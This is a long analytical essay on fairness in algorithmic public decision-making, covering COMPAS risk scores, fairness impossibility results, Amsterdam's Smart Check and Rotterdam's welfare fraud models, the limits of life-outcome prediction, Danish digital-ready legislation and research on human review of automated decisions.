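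The base rates are uncertain because they count arrests, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch Black offenders more often than white ones, the true base rates are closer together than 51% and 39%, and some white defendants whom the table counts as not reoffending did reoffend. Every row of the table would then be wrong, including those each side used to make its case, and recalculating fairness from the same arrest records would not reveal the error.

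The argument over measures also did not address how courts used the scores, which judges in Wisconsin saw at sentencing. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and his lawyer had agreed a plea deal after the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail. The judge saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violent crime, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. Tim Brennan, who co-founded Northpointe and helped create the score, testified on appeal that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that without the score. In Broward County, only 20% of the people whom the tool predicted would commit a violent crime did so. Equalising either side's preferred measure would not have settled whether a court may lengthen a sentence because of a crime someone might commit.

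### When the conflict disappears

COMPAS gives ten scores, so one might hope that the trouble lies in reducing them to a flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it does not. Their theorem concerns any method of giving people a probability, and three conditions that one could reasonably expect of it:

- *Calibration within groups*: among the people in each group who score 30%, 30% are true cases, and likewise for every other score.
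- *Balance for the positive class*: true cases have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the negative class*: people who are not true cases have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

The proof is short. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to its number of true cases. If ten people each score 30%, for example, three of them should be true cases. Let *y* be the average score of the true cases and *x* the average score of everyone else. In a group with base rate *p*, it follows that *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, or

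*x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

The two balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, so does *p*/(1 − *p*), and the equation can hold for both groups only when *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, meaning every true case scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%. For example, if faulty claims in North and South both averaged 60%, honest claimants would have to average 26.7% in North and 10% in South, as before.

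Neither exception helps much in practice. Nobody can predict human behaviour perfectly. When base rates are equal, the simplest way to meet all three conditions is to give everyone the same score, but identical scores are useless for choosing whom to investigate. More informative scores may also exist. Aiming to nearly meet all three conditions doesn't help much either, because that requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

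The theorem also applies to people, so replacing the software with caseworkers who estimate how likely each claimant is to have made a mistake does not remove the limits. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one condition over another. An operator can satisfy both balance conditions by giving up calibration, or keep calibration and accept unequal errors, but it must justify its choice on grounds other than the theorem. The economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe go further and criticise such measures for leaving out who has the power to set a system's goal.

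### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Researchers have rarely been able to follow a choice of this kind from design to live use. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of systems that public bodies use. Amsterdam's Smart Check is an exception because the city disclosed the model and its documentation. It is also a demanding test of technical responses because the city followed nearly all the usual advice on responsible design.

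Caseworkers in Amsterdam check each application for welfare benefits and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations. In 2019 Amsterdam began designing a model to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of their applications, saving €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the stated aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to return the money. Officials also had in mind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused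 tens of thousands of parents of fraud.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects the score. The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. Any application with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator.

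The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those cases carried the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the benefit population, so the training data overstated how common problems were. The label also reflected the judgement of city staff, and the city admitted that it was open to interpretation. If staff had been quicker to find fault with migrants' applications, the model would learn to do the same. A fairness test could miss this, because it would count an unjustified finding against a migrant as a correct flag.

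The city then had to choose a measure. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical audit by the news organisation Lighthouse Reports, applies four measures to the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
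| Share of those with nothing to investigate wrongly flagged (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was biased against Dutch applicants by the share of wrong flags, but against non-Dutch applicants by each of the other measures. The percentages imply base rates of about 47% and 60%, so some conflict between the measures was inevitable.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged, which Lighthouse calls the false positive share. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and argued that the share of flags that were wrong was more about efficiency than about harm to vulnerable groups. The reason is defensible, but the measure is easily confused with the false positive rate and is more lenient. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch share to 13.7% with the base rates unchanged, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would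 still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

The first model failed even the city's own test when analysts ran it in May 2022 on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

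The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which operators rarely do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and people with Dutch nationality.

To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, the team gave more weight to those of people with a Western nationality and less to those of people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse among cases without that label. This weakened the link in the data between having a non-Western nationality and being labelled as worth investigating. In new tests, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, and the model identified applications worth checking 20% more accurately than caseworkers did.

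After the reweighting, the gap in the share of wrong flags grew substantially, as one would expect from the arithmetic. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and their disadvantage grew too. The team did not try to correct the bias against men. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model that was fair to migrants overall could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

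### The Participation Council's objection

From autumn 2021 the city also presented its plans to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent them. Its members were sceptical from the start and remained so after two further meetings. The city acted on some of their comments, reducing the number of inputs and dropping age. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with valuable input on the model's design and use. But the council's main advice was not to build the system. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. It argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

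Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubts that the council would ever have supported Smart Check. He says the group had "too much emotion" about the benefit system and feared another scandal. He may be right that no design would have persuaded them, but this does not answer the argument about proportion.

In *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's public entry on Smart Check, the city lists proportionality among the model's advantages, because better predictions would mean fewer needless investigations. The city was comparing the model with its caseworkers, while the council was weighing a system that scored every applicant against the size of the problem it was meant to solve.

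The council's figure also matters for accuracy, because flags become less reliable as true cases become rarer. Suppose software as accurate as that in South, which missed 40% of true cases and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else, had to find 30 fraudulent applications among 1,000. It would flag 18 of them, along with 97 honest people. The comparison with Amsterdam is loose, since Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes. Even so, whether finding 18 cases justifies investigating 97 innocent people depends on how a city should treat its residents, and the answer can be no even if the 97 are spread evenly across groups.

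### The live pilot

The city went ahead with the project. Members of the elected city council learned of it only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker of the Green Party, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote.

During the pilot in the spring and summer of 2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It could not deny anyone a benefit. An enforcement officer checked each flagged application, a colleague then investigated if necessary, and another employee made the final decision. Unlike in the earlier test, an investigation had consequences for the applicant.

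Smart Check failed on both of its main aims. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The comparison with caseworkers is somewhat uncertain because accounts differ on how the model was used. The Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the two could not be tested side by side.

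Bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The caseworkers had shown the same pattern. Lighthouse also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a group the city had not examined in its own bias analysis.

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he was stopping the pilot. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

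### What Amsterdam's failure shows

De Koning and others on the team did not think the results justified abandoning Smart Check, and wanted perhaps another 12 months to refine it. They had a technical case. Lighthouse attributes the excess of flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could easily have raised. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, but some of it may have been chance. Suppose the pilot wrongly flagged one applicant in ten and half the applicants were women. A 22% difference would then mean about 88 wrongly flagged women and 72 wrongly flagged men, a gap that can easily arise by chance. Checking the smaller groups that worried de Zwart would take far more cases. But a longer trial would have exposed more applicants to investigations while the city was still finding out whether the model worked.

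The pilot was arguably also a success for testing, since it exposed a bad system within months. Other authorities did much less. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency CNAF had never audited its model for bias. But Smart Check had passed its tests before the pilot, so those tests did not reliably predict how it would behave in use. The pilot's results did not settle what to do next, either. The project team thought the model could be improved, while Groot Wassink thought he would find it very difficult to justify. The measurements gave him good reason to stop, but someone with his authority had to decide how much bias was too much.

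De Zwart considers the tests irrelevant. He thinks the city used every tool of responsible design on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea", because it is not legitimate to judge people by data about past behaviour when nobody can really predict what they will do. He asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. IJmker was glad of the city's careful protocols but worried that they had obscured political questions on which the city had yet to take a position, such as what kind of profiling is justified. She also recalls discussing with a colleague how else the city could have spent the money, for instance on more staff to make personal contact with residents. Van Trigt (2026) reports in *Amnesty International* that the organisation has called for a ban on government use of risk-profiling algorithms.

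The failure of one model after a short pilot is weak evidence that nobody could build a better one, but much stronger evidence that meeting a fairness measure does not settle whether a system is fair. Before the pilot, Smart Check had come close to equality on the measure the city had chosen, but this did not address the Participation Council's objection, and neither would a perfect result on that measure.

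The critics' position also has a difficulty, because cancelling the model sent applicants back to caseworkers whom the city had also found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, calls the cancellation "a bit like no decision" for this reason. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, agrees that the old process discriminates and says the council has always pointed this out. She and other advocates wanted the city to address its distrust of claimants and the rising cost of living instead.

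Human enforcement is under suspicion elsewhere in the Netherlands too. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, October 2026) describes an internal analysis at the national benefits agency UWV. According to the analysis, the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly, and the board had known of the findings since December. The minister for social affairs has asked for a thorough investigation. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by mid-2025 had postponed publication several times.

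## Should decisions reflect social complexity or simplify it?

When Amsterdam cancelled Smart Check, it went back to relying on caseworkers. One argument for this, despite their biases, is that a person can notice facts that a model has no input for. A caseworker may learn that an applicant's savings belong to a sick brother, or that the second tenant on the lease moved out last year. But caseworkers follow rules too, and a rule that covers thousands of people has to ignore nearly everything about each of them. A rule that gives two claimants the same benefit because they have the same income and rent disregards their debts, illnesses and relatives. This protects claimants from an official's likes and dislikes, but it fails those who would have been helped by the facts it ignores.

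### How states simplify in order to administer

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the American political scientist James Scott argued that a government cannot administer a society until it has made that society "legible", meaning uniform enough to record and compare. Villages once had their own measures, naming customs and arrangements for sharing land. States imposed standard weights, permanent surnames and land registers, largely to tax and conscript people.

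Scott's opening example is forestry. In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony began to treat a forest as a quantity of saleable wood. They then replanted to match their timber tables, often with straight rows of Norway spruce. The first crop did very well, but later ones grew much worse, because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and mixed species, which kept the soil fertile but did not appear in the tables.

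Official categories can also change the things they describe. French officials once taxed houses by counting doors and windows, which was easier than measuring floors, and peasants responded by building houses with fewer openings. Scott accepted some simplification, since a state needs the same kind of records to pay pensions or organise vaccination. He thought it became disastrous when confident planners had the power to impose their scheme and the public was too weak to resist.

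### What Rotterdam's score left out

Gathering more facts does not necessarily solve Scott's problem. From 2017, Rotterdam used a machine learning model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to flag suspected fraud among its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model used 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills, while Amsterdam's used 15. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues report in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the scores also drew on people's mental health history and relationships.

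A model that uses this many inputs is complicated, but it can still capture very little of a person's situation. An entry for poor Dutch does not show whether a claimant's daughter fills in the forms correctly. The end of a relationship can mean that a woman fled a violent husband or that she is hiding a new partner, and a record of the date does not distinguish the two. An investigator may find out, but only after the model has flagged her, and she then has to supply the missing facts under suspicion. Some flagged recipients only had to show documents such as bank statements. Lighthouse Reports describes home visits to others, in which investigators reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands or loss of the benefit.

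The city paused the model in 2021. Outside auditors had found that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of the data could bias the results, according to an investigation by Lighthouse and the magazine WIRED, carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The journalists later obtained the model and its training data, rebuilt the system and concluded that it was inaccurate and discriminated by ethnicity and gender.

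In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes write that the bias fell disproportionately on migrant mothers in deprived areas. They argue that the city could have found the bias before using the model by examining the data's categories in light of the history of Dutch welfare. This is plausible, though such a reading is easier in hindsight. The city would also have had to test the model to learn how large the effect was.

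### Five abstraction traps

Programmers routinely describe a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything else, a practice they call abstraction. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that abstraction goes wrong when the aim is fairness, because fairness is a property of a court or a labour market, not of the software used there. They describe five traps that abstraction can lead to.

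- *Framing trap*: designers model too little of the system that is supposed to be fair. A developer may guarantee that a bail score keeps the racial gap in treatment below a set percentage, but the guarantee fails if judges follow the score in some cases and not in others.
- *Portability trap*: people move a tool to a setting it does not suit. The use of COMPAS at sentencing is an example.
- *Formalism trap*: designers treat a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. American regulators regard it as a warning sign if an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of another. Some researchers turned this ratio into a definition of discrimination, but in law it is only a first step, before the questions about business necessity and less harmful alternatives.
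- *Ripple effect trap*: designers overlook how a tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. Courts punish in order to deter and rehabilitate as well as to lock up dangerous people. A risk score puts a number only on the danger, and judges may come to give that more weight.
- *Solutionism trap*: designers start from the technology and never ask whether to build it. In Amsterdam, it was the Participation Council that raised this question.

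Selbst and colleagues suggest that designers who claim a system is fair should model at least one social element, such as how judges respond to a score. They do not want designers to model everything, because that would remove the benefit of abstraction. De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, point out that organisations need abstraction too. In a public employment service, each department works from a shortened version of a case, and problems arise when it omits a factor that turns out to be critical. The traps therefore also apply to paper forms and statutes. They are worth checking for in a particular system, but they do not show that officials would do better without it.

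### How a simple rule can cost both accuracy and equality

Claimants can understand simple rules, and courts can check them. Many people also expect simple rules to be fairer, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that under certain assumptions a simple rule for ranking applicants is never the best available, whether the goal is quality, equality or both.

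They assume that every applicant has a true value *f*, such as how well they would do at college. This value depends on a set of recorded facts *x* and not on whether the applicant belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. Members of D are less likely to have the facts that go with a high value. If *μ* is the share of the population with given facts and group membership, then for any two sets of facts with *f*(*x*) > *f*(*x*′),

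*μ*(*x*, A)/*μ*(*x*, D) > *μ*(*x*′, A)/*μ*(*x*′, D)

A simple rule sorts people into cells by looking at some facts and ignoring others, and gives everyone in a cell that cell's average value. Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a rule by its efficiency, the average value of the people admitted, and its equity, the share of them who come from D. They prove that for any simple rule that puts people of different values in the same cell, some more complicated rule does at least as well on both measures for every number of places, and better on both for at least one number. The theorem assumes a technical condition that rules out coincidental ties between averages.

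Suppose a college has 200 applicants, half from a rich area and half from a poor one. Each applicant's value depends on their grades and an admissions essay.

| Grades | Essay | Value | Applicants from rich area | Applicants from poor area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| Strong | Weak | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Weak | Strong | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Weak | Weak | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The college has 50 places and, to keep things simple, looks only at grades. A hundred applicants have strong grades, so it draws lots among them. On average, those admitted have a value of 75, and 30% come from the poor area. Suppose the college instead first admits the ten applicants from the poor area who have both strong grades and strong essays, then draws lots among the other 90. The average value rises to about 77 and the share from the poor area to 38%. This rule does better on both measures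 whenever there are fewer than 100 places. With 100 or more, the two rules give the same result.

The improved rule treats applicants from the two areas differently. If the college read everyone's essay and ignored where they lived, all 50 places would go to people with strong grades and strong essays. The average value would rise to 90, but only 20% of those admitted would come from the poor area, fewer than when the college looked at grades alone. So the theorem does not show that adding facts to a rule makes it fairer. Kleinberg and Mullainathan themselves give an example in which the fuller ranking is less equal at some admission rates. They allow rules to use group membership partly because institutions often consider factors such as region or past schooling. If the groups are races, discrimination law may forbid the improved rule.

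Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that simplification creates a reason to discriminate. Among applicants with strong grades, those from the rich area have an average value of 77 and those from the poor area 70, because fewer applicants from the poor area wrote strong essays. A college that wants only the best students and has not read the essays would therefore count an address in the poor area against an applicant, and all 50 places would go to applicants from the rich area. If it had read the essays, it would learn nothing more from the address. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment on American rules that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial gaps in employers' calls to applicants widened after the rules took effect. One explanation is that employers who could no longer see whether applicants had a record used race to guess.

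This is a serious objection to the common advice to collect less data, but it depends on the college knowing the true average value in every cell. An operator has to estimate those averages from past cases, and each added fact leaves fewer past cases in each cell.

### How much detail helps prediction

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how much very detailed data helps in practice. It used a long-running American study of children born in large cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues gave researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine (*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, 2020). Participants had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction, material hardship and whether the child's main carer had lost a job. They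 saw the outcomes for half of the families and predicted the rest. The organisers scored the entries on families whose outcomes they had kept hidden, so teams could not tune their models to the answers.

They used the measure

R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *y* is the true outcome, *ŷ* the prediction and *ȳ* the average in the training data. A perfect model scores 1, and one that gives every family the average scores 0.

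A total of 160 teams submitted valid entries, and many used machine learning. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists best scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss. Even with a score of 0.23, the typical error is only about 12% smaller than the error from guessing the average. The organisers built a benchmark with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries were only somewhat better than this benchmark, and many were worse. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so the choice of method made little difference.

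To find out what the data had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. One girl, whom they call Hennessey, had a grade average of 1.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, although the best model had predicted 2.71. At nine she had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the most distant answer available, but it was too coarse to show that the two fought physically and that her mother sometimes threw her out. A boy called Charles scored 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15 because he spent that one term attending online school from the basement, where he played video games. The survey had stopped before he moved there. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour, whom no survey question covered, had got her ready for school each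 morning when she was small.

Lundberg and colleagues split prediction error into two parts. *Irreducible error* is the variation among people whose records are identical, and *learning error* is a model's mistake in estimating the average for such people. Asking more questions can reduce the irreducible error, but it tends to increase the learning error because fewer people share any given set of answers. If all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, the possible combinations of answers would far outnumber the people who have ever lived. The interviewers also found no short list of extra questions that would have helped much. A social worker who met Hennessey might well have learned what the survey missed, but would not necessarily have predicted most children's grades better.

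Later tests have mostly produced similar results. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues extended the exercise to 484 outcomes from the same study and trained up to 15,160 models for each (*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, October 2026). Most outcomes were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable ones, the elaborate procedure typically predicted little better than a very simple one.

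*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar contest in the Netherlands to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Models were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the births and is usually right when it predicts one. The best model trained on government records of 4 million people scored 0.59, and the best trained on a survey of about a thousand people scored 0.76. These scores are not directly comparable because births were more common in the survey sample, but the records-based model also did no better when both models made predictions for the same people. A language model and another neural network built for life histories, both trained on the records, scored 0.57.

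Complexity helped somewhat in the Dutch contest, where the best models scored three times as high as a basic demographic formula. But a model that used only people's own answers about whether and when they wanted children scored 0.64, and most survey entries failed to beat it. Asking people can therefore predict outcomes better than using a great deal of data about them, although claimants have a reason to slant their answers when money depends on them. Chance explains only part of the error. Sivak and colleagues simulated the randomness of conception and pregnancy, and estimated that a model limited only by that randomness could score between 0.86 and 0.96.

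Other kinds of data may do better. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) reports success with essays by people born in Britain in 1958, but cautions that their school careers may not resemble those of pupils today.

Prediction can still be useful for ranking. In the New York bail study, a model that could not predict what any one defendant would do still ranked defendants better than judges did. The evidence bears more directly on how complex a model should be. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check whether a complex model beats a simple one or an expert in their own setting, and whether the gain justifies the effort of building and understanding it. The contests used surveys and Dutch registers, so a welfare agency with other records could get a different result, but it would have to run the comparison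 to find out. If a model with four inputs predicts nearly as well as one with 315, an agency has little justification for recording anyone's mental health history.

### Goals that politicians leave vague

To use a model, a government also has to simplify its aims. Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, note that users of machine learning have to specify the quantity it should optimise. Politicians often avoid being so specific. If a benefit is meant by law to protect children and encourage work, a party that cares about child poverty and one that cares about employment can both vote for it. They can then act without agreeing on what the problem is, which is useful if Rittel and Webber were right that such problems have no final formulation. But a developer has to know how much hardship for a child is acceptable for each extra parent in work.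 Coyle and Weller conclude that explaining such systems will expose trade-offs that policymakers had left implicit.

In *The Tensions Between Explainable AI and Good Public Policy*, the economist Coyle (2020) doubts that governments can always supply such a figure, arguing that nobody can reduce law and regulation to clearly stated goals for an algorithm. Agencies that use models therefore need better techniques for explaining them, but they also need to be open about how they govern those models.

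There is a good case for welcoming the pressure to be explicit. When a law is vague, caseworkers still have to make the trade-off, and they may make it differently from one another and leave no record of how. The Austrian employment service had written down its groups and thresholds, so economists could test whether the middle group really benefited most, and critics could object to giving that group preference.

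Stating goals explicitly can also do harm. A coalition that agreed on a vague law may split over the exact figure and leave claimants with no law at all. Officials may pick whichever goal is easiest to measure, as happened when American hospitals used a score that predicted health spending. Selbst and colleagues add that the meaning of fairness shifts as courts and voters argue over it, and that writing one version into code means taking a side.

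Stating a goal in software also doesn't make it public. The Austrian service, for example, did not explain its choice of time windows. For benefits and penalties, an explicit goal is probably a gain when elected politicians debate it before anyone builds the system and can revise it later. If only the vendor and a few officials know the goal, the public loses the compromise without getting a stated goal it can dispute.

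### Simplifying the policy instead of modelling the person

A government can also ask less about people in the first place. Denmark has gone furthest in making this a general method of lawmaking. Olsen's presentation in *Leveraging the process of legislative drafting as a stepping stone towards digital policymaking* uses public debt collection to show the problem. Different types of debt had different interest rates, time limits, fees, rights of appeal and rules on withholding wages, and better software could not have made those rules consistent. The data on individual debts was also incomplete.

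In January 2018, parties from across the Danish parliament agreed that new laws should be "digital-ready". The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Political agreement regarding digital-ready legislation* made this the default from 1 July that year. Ministries must assess early on how officials will carry out a proposed law, and include the result in the notes to the bill. They work from seven principles: simple and clear rules, digital communication, criteria that allow automated decisions, shared definitions and data across agencies, data security, use of common public IT systems, and protection against fraud and error. According to the agency's *What is digital-ready legislation?*, a law can depart from these principles for specific reasons, such as the best interests of a child. The agency's *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021) described the effort as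 "on target, but not there yet".

Suppose a law gives extra money to parents who are "in practice" raising a child alone. An official has to look into each household, and two officials may disagree. A digital-ready version might pay any parent who is the only adult registered at their address. Most single parents would get their money faster, without an interview about their private life, and could work out in advance whether they qualify. But a mother whose former partner has moved out and is still registered at her address would not get the money, while a couple who live together but are registered at separate addresses would.

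Danish legal scholar Gøtze (2024) credits digital-ready law with greater efficiency and more equal treatment, but warns that it can threaten the rule of law. Gøtze sees balancing fixed criteria against open-ended discretion as a key challenge. Motzfeldt (2024), in *An emerging new sub discipline within Danish Administrative Law*, observes that Danish digital administration sometimes produces incorrect decisions, which strains the principle that an authority must itself establish the facts of each case.

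A fixed rule of this kind has a political advantage over Rotterdam's model. Parliament votes on it, anyone can read it, and nobody loses money for resembling people who broke the rules in the past. But legislators may choose a criterion because a register already contains it. The address rule is convenient, but it may not capture what parliament meant by raising a child alone.

Removing all conditions would simplify decisions further. Suppose a city has 1,000 households, 200 of them poor, and €240,000 a month to spend. If it could identify the poor households perfectly, it could pay each of them €1,200. If it paid every household equally, each would get €240, which is €960 less for a poor family that the targeted scheme would have reached. But if 40% of the poor households fail to apply or are wrongly refused, 80 families get nothing from the targeted scheme and would be better off with the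 equal payment. They are likely to include families put off by long forms or home visits.

The city could avoid this choice by paying every household €1,200 a month and recovering the money from the other 800 through taxes. It would then have to raise €1.2 million a month instead of €240,000, and better-off households would pay more tax. The tax office would have to assess incomes, but a mistake there would not leave a poor family without that month's payment. Welfare investigators would also have less to look for, because claimants would have no reason to hide a partner if their payments did not depend on living alone.

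Equal payments work worst for people whose needs differ widely. Administering a flat child benefit takes little more than a birth certificate and an address. But a wheelchair user who needs a converted bathroom and daily help cannot live on the same supplement as someone with mild hearing loss. A disability benefit therefore has to vary, and somebody has to assess what each person needs.

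## Does human review keep automated decisions accountable?

Lawmakers who let software assess people's needs usually want an official involved too. Human review rules require that a person check a system's output or be able to override it. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents with such rules or guidance, 23 of them laws or bills. The mildest rules restrict decisions that software makes alone. Others stress that officials have discretion to override the output. The strictest require "meaningful" review, as Washington State does for high-impact decisions involving facial recognition.

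Human review is appealing because it seems to combine the consistency of software with an official's ability to respond to unforeseen cases. It gives affected people someone to talk to and courts someone to question. A legislature can also require a reviewer without finding out whether the software works.

To check an automated decision properly, a reviewer needs time, information, authority and a reason to disagree. An official with 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If the files contain only what the software has already used, the official has little to check its score against. The official also needs the authority to change the result. Even then, many will accept the software's result if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written justification.

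### How well people judge a system's advice

A reviewer can make things worse by overruling software that was right. Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer who reverses half of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones corrects 50 and spoils 45, which is hardly worth the trouble. If the reviewer reverses 10% of the right ones, the number of errors rises from 100 to 140. In general, if the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer reverses a share *c* of the wrong decisions and a share *w* of the right ones, review reduces errors only if

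*c*/*w* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

When the software is wrong in 10% of cases, human review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. When it is wrong in 40% of cases, the reviewer need only be more than one and a half times as likely. The more accurate the software is, the better the reviewer must be at telling wrong decisions from right ones. This calculation counts all errors equally, but a legislature may reasonably accept several needless approvals to prevent one wrongful refusal.

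Green concludes that the vast majority of research, including some of Green's own, suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies expect. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict how criminal defendants would behave if released before trial. Participants who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and could not tell how accurate the score was. The score also raised their predictions of risk for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants. In a 2021 experiment with 2,140 people, Green and Chen found that seeing a score made participants give more weight to risk in their decisions. Selbst and colleagues had worried that scores would have this effect on judges.

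In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,400 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany, because members of the public in an online experiment may be careless in ways that professionals are not. The professionals made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a system that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow advice from either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and showed that they needed guidance on when to override the advice.

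*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), an American experiment, found an even stronger effect. In it, 528 people chose among job applicants for 16 occupations, with advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with neutral advice, they chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the advice favoured one race, they favoured that race too, in up to 90% of cases. The advice swayed some people even though they thought it was poor.

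These participants knew that no real applicant would lose a job. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial with real defendants in Dane County, Wisconsin. The court gave the judge a risk score in a randomly chosen portion of nearly 1,900 cases. The score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, but replacing the judge with the score would have made them worse. This doesn't contradict the New York bail study, which tested a much more elaborate model, but it is a reason not to assume that software always decides better than the person reviewing it.

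*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with a system did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people alone outperformed the system, and to hurt when the system alone outperformed people. This fits the formula above and suggests that review is most useful where reviewers have knowledge the software lacks.

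### Child-welfare staff who caught the errors

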